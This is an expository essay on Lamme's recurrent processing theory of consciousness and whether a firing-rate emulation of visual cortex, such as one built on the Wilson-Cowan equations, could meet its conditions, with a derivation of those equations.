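# Whether firing-rate cortical models could satisfy recurrent processing theory

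## Cortical feedback, conscious seeing and models without spikes

Recurrent processing theory is one of several scientific theories about which kinds of brain activity are conscious. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, of the University of Amsterdam, based it mainly on recordings from the visual system. According to the theory, we see something consciously when activity in the visual parts of the brain runs in loops, with later stages of processing acting back on earlier ones. Firing-rate models come from a different line of work. They describe brain tissue mathematically, tracking how active groups of nerve cells are but leaving out the individual electrical pulses through which the cells communicate. Many of them contain loops of the kind Lamme has in mind. This raises the question of whether such a model could satisfy his theory, and so whether a computer running it would count as seeing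 if the theory is true.

### Spikes, synapses and firing rates

A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane, which input from other cells raises or lowers. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, in which the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases a chemical transmitter that changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, typically receives thousands of synapses of both kinds, so whether it fires usually depends on how many excitatory and inhibitory spikes arrive within a short window, rather than on any single spike.

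According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), neuroscientists who record from a single cell usually care less about its individual spikes than about its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A rate is always an average, and the simplest kind is an average over time. A cell that fires 20 spikes in half a second has a rate of 40 spikes per second. An experimenter can also average over repeated showings of the same image. If a cell fires a total of 50 spikes in the same 10-millisecond slot across 100 showings, its rate in that slot is 50 spikes per second. A rate can also be an average over a group of similar cells. If 100 out of 1,000 cells fire within the same 5 milliseconds, the group's rate at that moment is 20 spikes per second, even if no cell has fired more than once.

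Averaging spikes into a firing rate discards their exact timing. Two groups of a thousand cells could both average 20 spikes per second per cell over half a second, even if one group's spikes fall at random moments and the other's come in volleys, with many cells firing within a few milliseconds of each other. Only the second group shows synchrony. Nobody has established whether rate or synchrony matters for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the question of which electrical property matters as open, and lists synchrony between brain areas as one candidate alongside spike rate.

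### A flashed image

Suppose a photograph of a face appears on a screen for a fraction of a second. Signals travel from the eye through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Each V1 neuron has a receptive field, the patch of the scene where a suitable stimulus makes it fire. For most V1 neurons, that stimulus is simple, such as an edge at a certain tilt. Activity then spreads from V1 along two main routes. One runs through area V4 to the temporal lobe, where some neurons respond selectively to faces. The other runs through motion-sensitive areas to the parietal lobe.

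This first passage is the feedforward sweep. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, compared response latencies, the delays between when an image appears and when each part of the brain first responds. According to *Measuring unconscious cognition*, they pooled 48 studies and found a wave of activity that travels from the back of the brain to the front. It reaches most cortical areas, including prefrontal and primary motor cortex, within about 150 milliseconds.

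That schedule leaves each level about 10 milliseconds before the next one responds. Lamme gives the same figure in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) and says the sweep reaches the whole brain in 100 to 150 milliseconds. The total depends on the species and on which area is taken as the endpoint. It is roughly 100 to 120 milliseconds in monkeys and may be 200 in humans. In his latest summary of the theory, part of *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), Lamme writes that the extraction of features such as motion, orientation and colour lasts until about 100 milliseconds, and that the sweep may go on to the frontal motor areas at about 200.

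The 10-millisecond figure justifies the word "feedforward". A neuron that fires 100 spikes per second, a high rate for cortex, fires once every 10 milliseconds. If the next level responds within that time, the cell must have passed the signal on with roughly one spike and had no time to use feedback from the levels above. So the front of the wave carries almost no feedback, but the cells behind it keep firing, and signals from higher areas have begun to reach them.

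In those 10 milliseconds a single cell fires at most once, so its firing rate over time gives almost no information about the sweep. The share of a group of cells that fires in that time is still well defined. A model without spikes can therefore describe the sweep, provided that its variables stand for groups of cells or for averages over many showings of the image.

While the feedforward sweep is still on its way to the frontal lobe, neurons in the visual cortex begin to exchange signals through feedback connections, which run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections, which link neurons within the same area. A V1 cell that at first responded only to the edge inside its receptive field now fires more strongly or more weakly depending on the wider scene, such as whether the edge belongs to the face or to the wall behind it. The cell's changed output alters activity in higher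 areas, which in turn alters the feedback they send down. This exchange is recurrent processing. If it spreads far enough to include frontal regions, the viewer can attend to the face, hold it in working memory and report having seen it.

### What "conscious" means in the theory

Recurrent processing theory is a claim about where in this sequence experience begins. According to Lamme, the feedforward sweep is unconscious however far it travels, even when it has activated face-selective neurons and the motor cortex is preparing a response. Conscious seeing starts when higher and lower visual areas interact through recurrent loops. These local loops might be sufficient for conscious seeing, and the later spread to the frontal lobe adds the ability to report the experience and use it in thought. Lamme bases the claim on experiments with masked images, anaesthetised animals and awake monkeys,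 in which recurrent activity accompanies seeing but feedforward activity alone does not.

Lamme's theory concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is narrower than what "conscious" means in everyday speech. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see red. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, in which a state's content is available for reasoning, speech and the deliberate control of action. The two normally occur together, which is why we can usually find out what people see by asking them. But Lamme thinks phenomenal consciousness can occur without access. Someone might experience the face and be unable to say so because the loops never spread beyond visual cortex.

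This complicates testing the theory, because a report can no longer be the final test of whether an experience took place. Lamme accepted this in 2006 and proposed that scientists could go as far as to define consciousness as recurrent processing, much as zoologists class dolphins as mammals despite their appearance. He did not insist that the definition was correct, and his stated aim was to put brain measurements on an equal footing with behaviour. The theory gives a condition under which visual activity is conscious, but Lamme did not claim to explain why loops should feel like anything, which is the "hard problem" of consciousness.

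Many researchers reject the condition. In a paper that grew out of a 2022 public debate among proponents of rival theories, Mudrik and colleagues concluded that the field has more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is. Stanislas Dehaene, who defended the global neuronal workspace theory in the debate, places consciousness later than Lamme does, at the point where a signal spreads suddenly across a network that includes frontal and parietal cortex.

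*Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* reports contrary evidence. Researchers disrupted early or late visual processing with magnetic pulses and found that conscious perception depended critically on the early activity. They judged this inconsistent with the idea that later recurrent processing supports consciousness. They acknowledge that a defender can reply that the later phase needs input from the earlier one, so disrupting early activity would disrupt recurrent processing too. That reply seems fair, though it also makes the theory harder to test with such pulses.

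### Emulations, and two ways to simplify one

An emulation is a model that aims to reproduce the workings of a particular brain or brain region as well as its outputs. A program that prints the right name when given a photograph matches one output of the visual system, but it may use any method. An emulation of someone's visual cortex would need counterparts of that person's visual areas and the connections among them, and its activity would have to unfold as it does in that person's cortex.

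Modellers choose both a level of description and a grain, which are easy to confuse. The level of description is the kind of variable the model uses. For the same V1 cell, a modeller can compute the sodium and potassium currents through its membrane, only the times of its spikes, or only its firing rate. The grain is how many real neurons one unit of the model stands for, such as a single cell or a thousand neighbours lumped together.

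A model's grain is independent of whether it contains spikes, but people conflate the two because simplified models often have a coarse grain and no spikes. For a patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons, a model with 10,000 variables, each the firing rate of one neuron, has a fine grain but no spikes. A network of ten spiking units, each standing for a thousand neurons, has a coarse grain but does contain spikes. The Wilson-Cowan equations, a widely used pair of equations for the average activity of one excitatory and one inhibitory population, have a coarse grain and no spikes.

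The distinction between grain and level matters because it determines whether adding units can fix a rate model. If the model fails to distinguish neighbouring cells with different preferences, its builders can add units until it does. Adding units will not help if the problem is that the model has no spikes.

Suppose someone builds an emulation of visual cortex using only firing rates, with no spikes, and reproduces its feedback loops accurately. When the image of the face arrives, activity crosses the model's levels at about 10 milliseconds each. Units representing the temporal lobe then excite units representing V1, with the same delays as the real connections, and activity in the model's V1 begins to depend on the wider scene at about the same time as in the living brain. Does the model have recurrent processing in the sense that the theory requires?

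Lamme's own statements support both answers. In 2006 he described recurrence in biological terms, as making the neurons on both sides of a synapse active at the same time and so triggering lasting changes in the synapse. He suggested that the receptors involved might lead to a deeper understanding of consciousness. A model with only firing rates has no receptors, and its connections stay fixed unless the modeller adds a rule for changing them. However, a table of commitments that the theorists prepared for Mudrik and colleagues gives functionalism as the entry for recurrent processing theory. On this view, a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not the material that plays that role. The entry adds that the functions in question "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". On that wording, the missing spikes seem much less important, and it may even be unclear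 how much the theory still depends on loops.

Either answer is conditional on recurrent processing theory. A yes would mean that the emulation sees if the theory is true, but other theories imply different conclusions about the same machine. Dehaene holds that machines could in principle have the architecture behind conscious processing, but an emulated visual cortex running by itself would lack the brain-wide broadcast that his theory requires. Proponents of integrated information theory identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects in a physical system and deny that it is a computation. On their view, reproducing the brain's computations is not enough to reproduce its experience.

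Lamme's theory is unusual among these in that a stretch of visual cortex might qualify as conscious even if it could not report what it sees. The builders of such an emulation could not ask it what it sees, so they would have to judge from its internal activity, as Lamme recommended for coma, anaesthesia and animals. They would need that judgement to decide whether they may run, damage and delete the emulation like any other program, or owe it some of the care they owe a laboratory animal.

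## What recurrent processing theory requires of a brain

Lamme has restated his theory many times, and its requirements have changed. He first held that feedback had to reach V1 before a person could see anything, but Mudrik and colleagues report that he has since dropped that condition. In 2006 he emphasised synapses that change with use. In the table of commitments printed with the 2022 debate, both NMDA receptors and learning are marked "possibly", and the loops' main function is to organise a scene into objects. To know what an emulation would need, we have to separate what Lamme takes consciousness to be from his reasons for thinking that loops produce it, and from the signs he uses to detect loops in a brain.

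### Four stages on two axes

The most stable part of the theory is a four-stage scheme that goes back to Lamme's *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010). The scheme sorts visual processing by two independent questions. The first is how far activity travels from the visual areas towards the frontal areas that handle thought and action, which Lamme thinks depends on whether the stimulus attracts attention. The second is whether activity only runs forward or areas also exchange signals in loops.

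Combining the two answers gives the four stages. Both feedforward stages are unconscious, whether activity stays within visual cortex or reaches the frontal lobe. Simon van Gaal and colleagues found, for instance, that a stimulus participants could not see still triggered the frontal processes that hold back a response. When loops stay within visual cortex, Lamme calls the result "seeing", meaning phenomenal consciousness. When they also include the frontal lobe, the person has "knowing" as well, meaning access consciousness.

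Under recurrent processing theory, sophisticated output does not prove that a system sees. Lamme's *The Crack of Dawn* describes a camera that finds a face, labels it with the person's name and waits for everybody to smile before taking the picture. Lamme writes that the camera does not see. He would say the same of a feedforward model of the whole visual system, however accurately it named what was in front of it.

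Lamme's commitments, and how firmly he holds each of them, are these:

| Question | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| What is consciousness? | Recurrent processing among sensory areas is enough for phenomenal experience | Core claim, which he offered in 2006 as a possible definition |
| | Feedforward activity is unconscious, however far it travels | Core claim |
| | Loops that reach the frontal lobe add access and report | Core claim |
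| | Feedback must reach V1 | Abandoned |
| Why would loops produce it? | They combine separate features into objects and scenes | His main reason in 2025 |
| | They let the system integrate more information, provided that cells keep their selectivity | An argument he takes from Giulio Tononi's work |
| | They make connected cells active together, which triggers learning | Asserted in 2006, "possibly" in 2025 |
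| How can we detect it? | By neural signs of loops, which may outweigh what a person reports | Core claim, which his rivals reject |
| What rules out trivial loops? | Some further condition | He accepts the need for one |

### Where Lamme draws the boundary

Lamme bases the core claims on cases that nearly everyone would classify the same way. A person who is awake and describes a face in detail is seeing it. Backward masking can produce a clear case of not seeing. An experimenter flashes an image and replaces it almost at once with a second one, the mask. When this works fully, participants do no better than chance at saying whether there was a first image. Blindsight is a similar case. People with damage to V1 deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet when forced to guess they can often tell whether something there is moving up or down.

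Lamme accepts the denials in these cases but doubts them in others. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one task fail to report something else in plain view. Lamme argues that they may have seen it and forgotten it, because reporting requires attention and memory as well as vision. This explanation doesn't fit a participant in a masking experiment, who is attending to the right spot and ready to press a button. The distinction is principled, but applying it takes judgement. One case Lamme treats as unclear in *The Crack of Dawn* is that of split-brain patients, whose left hand can draw an object they say they did not see.

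Having fixed the extremes, he looks for what differs between them. Selectivity does not differ, since most visual neurons prefer the same features under anaesthesia as in an awake animal. Category recognition does not differ either. Dehaene and colleagues found that a masked, unseen digit 7 speeds up or slows down a later judgement about whether another number is above or below 5, so the brain must have sorted the 7 by its value.

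When a person reports seeing something, loops connect the visual and frontal areas, so either the frontal activity or the loops could be what matters. In 2006 Lamme concluded that it must be the loops, because masked images can activate frontal neurons without anyone seeing the images. But the masking experiments show only that a brief burst of frontal activity is not enough. Dehaene's theory requires a sustained, brain-wide exchange, which masking also prevents, so these experiments do not favor Lamme's theory over his. To distinguish the theories, Lamme needs cases where loops stay within visual cortex, and in those cases nobody reports seeing anything.

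### Why loops might matter

Lamme now puts the unity of seeing first among his reasons. The brain has some 30 to 40 visual areas that process different kinds of information, yet we see one scene. A face-selective cell cannot combine this information, because it responds to faces whatever their colour, size or expression. To see the brown face of a sad friend, a brain has to connect the activity that represents a face with the activity that represents that colour and that expression. In Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme argues that local loops make these connections. He cites an experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues (2012), in which faces that participants could not see still activated the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Participants consciously saw a face only when this region interacted with lower visual areas.

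A second experiment by Fahrenfort's group (2017) used Kanizsa figures, in which discs with wedges cut out make us see the edges of a shape that isn't drawn. The researchers could decode from activity in visual cortex whether the discs had high or low contrast and whether they were arranged to produce the illusory shape. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory shape but not the signal for contrast. The attentional blink, the period of about half a second after spotting one target in a rapid stream when people tend to miss the next, disrupted neither. Lamme takes this to be the pattern we should expect if loops organise the scene before attention comes in.

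Dehaene replied in the debate that a theory of consciousness has to explain why some perceptual organisation is conscious, not perceptual organisation as such. This seems to be their main disagreement. If a brain can organise a scene unconsciously, there is no more reason to link consciousness to the loops that do so than to the feedforward sweep. Lamme concedes part of the point. After reviewing the evidence, he found that the brain performs a surprisingly large set of visual functions unconsciously, and he reserved consciousness for elaborate, step-by-step processing that takes over when those mechanisms fail.

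Lamme's second reason comes from Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory. In the early version that Lamme cites, consciousness is the capacity of a system to integrate information. A system has this capacity if its parts strongly influence each other and it can take on many different states. The cortex and thalamus have the right connections for this, but the cerebellum does not, although it too is full of neurons. Lamme concluded that the cortical regions taking part in the loops determine only what kind of experience results. There can also be more than one loop. Someone who watches a stream of letters and fails to report the shapes around it might have one conscious representation of the letters and another of the shapes.

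The requirement of many possible states limits how strong the loops can be. Ten independent cells that can each be active or silent have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint states. If the connections between them are so strong that all ten switch on and off together, they have only two joint states. A face cell in such a group would respond to houses as readily as to faces. Lamme requires that cells stay selective during recurrent processing, so that each still contributes something of its own. Epileptic seizures are an example of excessive synchrony. Melanie Boly, who presented integrated information theory in the debate, pointed out that in a generalised tonic-clonic seizure neurons fire maximally and in close synchrony while consciousness vanishes.

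So the loops have to be strong enough for cells to change one another's activity and weak enough for the cells to remain different. Lamme wrote in 2006 of recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength" but gave no number for the lower limit. Tononi's argument may support the importance of loops, but it does not carry over to Lamme's theory unchanged. Integrated information theory in its present form concerns what the parts of a system could do to each other, and on that theory even silent neurons can contribute to an experience. Lamme's theory concerns signals that neurons actually exchange.

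The third reason is that loops keep the cells on both sides of a synapse active together, which is the condition the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for strengthening it. Lamme held that feedforward activity leaves no lasting trace, and he concluded that we need consciousness in order to learn. This led him to the testable prediction that learning should follow the colour people experience, which depends on the surroundings, and not the wavelength of the light, even if people cannot report what they have learned.

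The feedforward sweep probably also supports Hebbian learning, though less than recurrent processing does. When a V1 cell helps to make a cell in the next area fire, the two are active within milliseconds of each other, which comes close to what Hebb described. Loops prolong and repeat this overlap. Lamme more specifically suggests a role for NMDA receptors, which open only when transmitter reaches a cell that is already excited, and which then start to strengthen the synapse. However, the 2025 table lists their activation by recurrent processing only as a possibility, and he has not said that a system without them would be unconscious.

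Synchrony plays a smaller part in the theory than one might expect. In 2006 Lamme wrote that loops support perceptual grouping, citing a review by Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer on "temporal binding", the idea that cells fire in synchrony to mark that they are responding to parts of the same object. But he did not include synchrony among the arguments he then gave for recurrence. Synchrony is one way loops might work, and whether they do work that way has to be settled by later experiments.

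### What the monkey experiments measured

The theory began with recordings from V1 in monkeys that looked at screens full of short lines. All the lines tilted the same way except those in one square patch, which were at right angles to the rest, so the patch stood out as a figure against a background. A V1 cell's receptive field is small enough to fit inside the patch. By swapping the two tilts and moving the patch, an experimenter can put exactly the same lines in the receptive field on two trials, once as part of the figure and once as part of the background.

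The cell's first response is the same whether the lines in its receptive field belong to the figure or the background. Roughly 100 milliseconds after the image appears, the cell begins to fire more strongly if the lines belong to the figure. This difference is called figure-ground modulation. Nothing within the receptive field could produce it, so the cell must be receiving information about the rest of the scene.

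In 1998 Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse compared awake and anaesthetised monkeys. Under anaesthesia the cells still preferred particular tilts and directions of motion, but figure-ground modulation disappeared. In an experiment they published in 2002, awake monkeys had to find a figure that was followed by a mask after a variable delay. When the delay was too short for the monkeys to detect the figure, the modulation also disappeared, but the first response to the lines remained.

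Hans Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme used no masks in their 2001 experiment. Monkeys had to look towards a figure when there was one and keep their eyes still on catch trials, which contained no figure. Sometimes they missed a clearly visible figure. On those trials the early response in V1 was normal but the later modulation was missing, although the image was the same as on trials when the monkey found the figure.

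The researchers then raised the share of catch trials. When figures are rare, a monkey has reason to require stronger evidence before it moves its eyes, and it misses more of them. This time the modulation was present even when the monkey failed to report the figure. Lamme took this to mean that the extra misses reflected a change in how the monkey decided, not what it saw. In the debate he said this result inspired him to propose that loops are enough for experience whether or not a report follows.

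The experiment can also be read as evidence against the theory. If the monkey's eye movement is the best evidence we have of what it saw, then the trials with modulation but no report are cases of recurrent processing without consciousness. Lamme's interpretation is natural because the experimenters changed only the number of catch trials, but it assumes that the decision comes after the experience, which the data cannot establish. Pieter Roelfsema's team recorded from monkeys in a task with a barely visible dot. V1 and V4 responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, while neurons in prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the monkeys reported it, even on trials without a dot. Dehaene argued from these results that the visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception. Lamme could say that the prefrontal activity reflected the monkeys' reports rather than their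 experience.

In all three experiments, the researchers recorded multi-unit activity in V1, the combined spiking of the neurons around the tip of an electrode, and averaged it over many trials. This gives a firing rate for a group of cells, though in relative units rather than spikes per second for each cell. Figure-ground modulation is a difference between two such averages, so a model that contained only firing rates could in principle show it. The result does not establish that the rate is what matters for consciousness, because an increase in firing may accompany changes in spike timing or at the synapses, which the average leaves out.

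A late increase in firing also does not prove that feedback caused it. Mudrik and colleagues point out that arousal signals rising slowly from deeper parts of the brain could arrive at about the right time. So could signals from a slower feedforward pathway, since the fibres that enter V1 from the thalamus do not all carry signals at the same speed. Lamme replies that he and his colleagues used lesions in monkeys to confirm that these particular signals came from feedback. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, but researchers who find a delayed signal in another species or area cannot assume that it comes from loops.

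Studies of people rely on more indirect measures. Steven Scholte and colleagues (2006) had participants watch a stream of black and white letters and report white vowels, while squares occasionally appeared in the textured background. Half of the participants later said they had not noticed the squares. Electrical and magnetic recordings from the head, together with brain scans, showed that the squares had nonetheless evoked recurrent interactions in visual areas. These interactions spread more widely in participants who reported the squares. None of these methods records individual neurons, so "recurrent processing" in such studies means a pattern of signals that researchers attribute to loops.

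### The missing ingredient

If loops between neurons are enough for consciousness, then consciousness is far more widespread than seems plausible. Neurons form loops in the spinal cord, and some neurons in the cortex do so even during the deepest unconsciousness. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme described this as a problem of panpsychism, the view that all beings or even lifeless objects have experiences, and wrote that many theories of consciousness seem to lead to it. One can accept that conclusion or look for "missing ingredients" that set a lower bound on which beings or devices are conscious.

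By 2025, Lamme considered it almost trivial to find recurrent interactions without consciousness, and he said the theory needed adjusting to specify what kind of interactions are necessary and how extensive they must be. Mudrik and colleagues ask how many neurons and areas a loop has to include. Exchange between V1 and its neighbour V2 might be enough, or the loop might have to extend as far as the temporal lobe. They also point out that feedback arrives earlier between neighbouring areas than between distant ones, so it is unclear how loops with different timings add up to one experience.

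Lamme's other arguments suggest candidates. If loops matter because they organise a scene, the spinal cord fails because it has no scene to organise. If the number of distinguishable states matters, a simple reflex loop fails because it has few. Plasticity is a third candidate, though it would not clearly exclude the spinal cord, whose synapses can also change. The choice makes a great difference to an emulation, because a rate model might have perceptual organisation and a large repertoire of states, whereas a requirement for a particular receptor would concern the material of the brain. Used as a lower bound, the candidates may also give different answers about animals, and the 2025 table allows that creatures as distant from us as insects may have the basic mechanisms of experience.

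A condition like this would also change the theory from "consciousness is recurrent processing" to "consciousness is recurrent processing of a particular kind", and most of the explanation might then come from the added condition.

### Are loops necessary, and are they enough?

In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Jeroen van Boxtel doubt that it is either. They agree with much of Lamme's framework, including the independence of attention and consciousness, but suggest that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene, for example that it is a beach, through feedforward processing alone. They also cite studies of perceptual suppression, in which one image keeps a second image out of awareness even though the second is in front of the eyes. Recordings in such studies show recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects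 that the subjects do not consciously see.

Lamme's 2025 table lists scene gist among the features that the feedforward sweep extracts unconsciously. On this view, the brain may classify a scene as a beach before any loops begin, and the viewer sees the beach only afterwards. Normal viewing cannot settle the matter, because loops start while the sweep is still under way. An experiment that blocked feedback and left the sweep intact would settle it. Lamme suggests using drugs or optogenetics, a method of switching chosen neurons on and off with light. He accepts that conscious experience under those conditions would seriously challenge his theory.

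In 2006 Lamme had already raised a related worry. Loops keep cells in higher areas active for longer, and the duration of activity in face-selective cells correlates strongly with how visible a masked face is. Perhaps visibility depends on the prolonged activity, and loops are only the usual means of sustaining it. He proposed interrupting feedback to V1 with magnetic pulses while recording from the face-selective cells. If those cells kept firing and the person still saw the face, feedback to V1 would not be necessary. Lamme no longer requires feedback to reach V1, so that result would weaken the theory less now than it would have in 2006, because loops among higher areas could be keeping the cells active.

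Perceptual suppression is harder for Lamme to explain. He cannot say that viewers saw the suppressed image and forgot it, because he counts continuous flash suppression, in which bright patches flashed to one eye hide an image shown to the other, among the safest cases of truly absent vision. He could dispute the recordings. In 2006 he described as unclear the evidence on binocular rivalry, where the two eyes receive different images and only one is visible at a time. Early work in monkeys suggested that V1 cells keep responding to the hidden image, while scans of people showed V1 activity following the visible one. Otherwise, he could say that the loops in question were too few, too weak or of the wrong kind. He may be right, but nobody can test that reply until he says which loops are of the right kind.

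## How a firing-rate model is derived from spiking neurons

A firing-rate model can contain the kind of loop that recurrent processing theory requires only if averaging spikes into rates preserves that kind of loop. According to *Firing rate models* (Braun, 2021), a cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 150,000 neurons, each with some 8,000 synapses. Modellers can hardly avoid averaging, because a model that included all of these, with the neurons' many kinds of ion channel, would take an enormous amount of computation to run.

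The best-known way of averaging comes from Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan's *Excitatory and Inhibitory Interactions in Localized Populations of Model Neurons* (1972), which compares brain tissue to a fluid whose molecules move at random while the fluid as a whole flows smoothly. Chow and Karimipanah (2019), in *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations*, make a similar comparison with the air in a room. We can judge whether the room will be comfortable from its temperature, pressure and mix of gases, without tracking each molecule. They add that in a system as tightly coupled as the brain, it is not clear which information we can ignore.

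### Counting cells

Wilson and Cowan start with a small patch of cortex whose cells lie close together. They assume the cells connect at random, but so densely that a path almost certainly links any two of them, so a cell's position within the patch makes no difference. They also rely on recordings by Vernon Mountcastle, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found many cells with nearly identical responses within small volumes of cortex.

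Two numbers describe the patch. E(t) is the proportion of excitatory cells that fire per unit of time at moment t, and I(t) is the corresponding proportion of inhibitory cells. For example, if excitatory cells fire at an average of 20 spikes per second, E is 0.02 per millisecond. Neither number depends on which particular cells fire, so the model discards the cells' identity from the start.

Earlier modellers had often used a single number to describe a population's activity. R. L. Beurle's 1956 model contained only excitatory cells, and Chow and Karimipanah explain that its steady activity was unstable, so a slight disturbance made it either die out or rise until it saturated. Wilson and Cowan gave inhibitory cells their own variable because most neurons either only excite or only inhibit other neurons.

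The next step is to work out how many cells are able to fire. After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a refractory period of r milliseconds. The refractory cells are therefore those that fired within the last r milliseconds, and the proportion that remains sensitive is

1 − ∫ E(t′) dt′, with the integral running from t − r to t.

If cells fire 20 spikes per second and have a refractory period of 2 milliseconds, 4 percent of them are refractory and 96 percent are sensitive. Real neurons recover gradually, and for a while only a strong input can make them fire. Wilson and Cowan leave this stage out of the main equations but add it in an appendix.

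### Input and thresholds

A sensitive cell fires if it receives enough input. Wilson and Cowan give the average input to an excitatory cell as

x(t) = ∫ α(t − t′) [c₁E(t′) − c₂I(t′) + P(t′)] dt′,

where the integral covers all earlier moments. The constants c₁ and c₂ represent the average numbers of excitatory and inhibitory synapses on each cell, P is input from outside the patch, and α describes how the effect of an input fades with time.

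This formula leaves out a good deal of biology. It applies the same α to every synapse, although some receptors stay open much longer than others. It also treats cells as adding up their inputs, so it makes no difference where a synapse sits on a neuron's dendrites (its branching input fibres) or which nearby synapses are active. That might matter. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) recounts a proposal by William Softky and Christof Koch that dendrites pick out spikes arriving within a millisecond or so of each other. A neuron that worked like this would respond differently to two inputs with the same average rate but different spike timing.

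All the cells receive roughly the same x if each has many synapses, but they do not all fire, because some need more input than others. Let D(θ) be the distribution of thresholds. The proportion of cells whose threshold lies below x is then

S(x) = ∫ D(θ) dθ, with the integral running from 0 to x.

When most thresholds cluster around one value, S is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Weak input excites few cells, and the curve levels off once the input is strong enough to excite nearly all of them. Suppose the median threshold is 2.8 and S is a logistic curve with steepness 1.2. An input of 1.6 then exceeds the thresholds of 19 percent of the cells, and an input of 4.0 exceeds those of 81 percent. Wilson and Cowan show that S has the same shape if all cells have the same threshold but different numbers of synapses.

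A single model neuron with a fixed threshold either fires or stays silent. The firing-rate model's smooth response curve comes from differences among cells, and it is steeper when the cells are more alike. The model therefore represents how much the cells differ but not which ones are more sensitive. If the same 190 out of 1,000 cells respond first every time a faint edge appears, the equations cannot represent that.

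### Multiplying two proportions

To get the proportion of cells that fire, Wilson and Cowan multiply the proportion that is sensitive by the proportion with enough input. If 96 percent are sensitive and a quarter have enough input, 24 percent fire. This is valid only if the two conditions are independent, and Wilson and Cowan note that they are not quite. Cells that receive strong input now have probably received it recently too, so they are more likely to have just fired and to be refractory. The product therefore overestimates the activity. Wilson and Cowan set this correlation to zero, arguing that random fluctuations in inputs and thresholds make it very small in a densely connected patch.

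The averaging also ignores correlations between different cells. This defines a mean-field theory, in which each cell responds to the average state of the others. Physicists first developed the method for magnets, whose atoms' spins affect one another. According to Chow and Karimipanah, it requires a group large enough, with members uncorrelated enough, for fluctuations around the average to vanish.

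An example shows how much the second part of the condition matters. Suppose that each of 10,000 cells has a 10 percent chance of firing in a short interval, so that 1,000 fire on average. If the cells are independent, the actual number typically differs from 1,000 by about 30, or 3 percent, and E describes the group well. If every pair of cells has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical difference is about 300, or 30 percent. Adding cells hardly reduces this percentage, because the shared fluctuations do not cancel. Gerstner and van Hemmen likewise found in *How to Describe Neuronal Activity* that mean firing rates are enough only when active neurons fire incoherently.

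### Averaging over time

Putting the pieces together gives an equation for the excitatory cells:

E(t + τ) = [1 − ∫ E(t′) dt′] × Sₑ(x(t)),

and a matching one for the inhibitory cells. The delay τ is the time between receiving the input and firing. These equations contain no individual spikes, but their variables can still change from one millisecond to the next. If many cells fired together in a volley, E would briefly jump.

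Wilson and Cowan then replace E and I by their averages over a short moving window. If activity changes little within the window, the proportion of refractory cells becomes r times the averaged E, and the integral in the formula for x becomes a constant times the averaged activity. They also approximate E(t + τ), the activity after a delay τ, by E + τ dE/dt. The result is an ordinary differential equation, which is much easier to analyse.

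Time averaging removes rapid changes. When Wilson and Cowan compared solutions with and without it, they found that it mainly removed a fading oscillation with a period of twice the refractory period, which they thought unlikely to exceed about 6 milliseconds. They judged the oscillation unimportant because its period depends almost entirely on the refractory period, so it cannot carry information about the stimulus. Cowan, Neuman and van Drongelen (2016) wrote in *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* that the averaging removes oscillations above 100 cycles per second.

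Ten milliseconds is also about the time the feedforward sweep takes to pass from one level of the visual system to the next. The equations can therefore describe the order in which areas become active, but they blur what happens within each step. They have more than enough time resolution to describe the slower exchange that begins around 100 milliseconds after an image appears.

The averaging also makes the refractory proportion a fixed multiple of the active proportion. Painchaud, Doyon and Desrosiers (2022), in *Beyond Wilson–Cowan dynamics*, gave the refractory cells their own variable and found that a single excitatory population could then oscillate, which the 1972 equations do not allow without inhibition. Like Wilson and Cowan, they neglected correlations, so the difference comes from the refractory cells alone.

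Some of the lost detail is easy to restore. *Fast Transients and Rate Models*, part of the online textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, gives a rate equation with an explicit time course for the synapses, so a modeller who thinks slow receptors matter can include their slowness without modelling spikes.

### The equations and a steady state

Wilson and Cowan make one last adjustment. They choose E = 0 and I = 0 to stand for the low background activity of resting cortex, so a small negative value means activity below that level. To make this a steady state, they shift each sigmoid down until S(0) = 0. The final equations are

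τₑ dE/dt = −E + (kₑ − rₑE) Sₑ(c₁E − c₂I + P)

τᵢ dI/dt = −I + (kᵢ − rᵢI) Sᵢ(c₃E − c₄I + Q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E, I | Proportions of excitatory and inhibitory cells firing per unit of time, relative to rest and averaged over a short window |
| t | Time |
| τₑ, τᵢ | Time constants, which set how quickly each group responds; about 10 milliseconds in one of Wilson and Cowan's examples |
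| c₁, c₂ | Strength of the excitatory and inhibitory connections onto excitatory cells |
| c₃, c₄ | Strength of the excitatory and inhibitory connections onto inhibitory cells |
| P, Q | Input from outside the patch to excitatory and inhibitory cells |
| Sₑ, Sᵢ | Sigmoid response curves of the two groups |
| kₑ, kᵢ | Highest values the shifted curves can approach, slightly below 1 |
| rₑ, rᵢ | Refractory periods |

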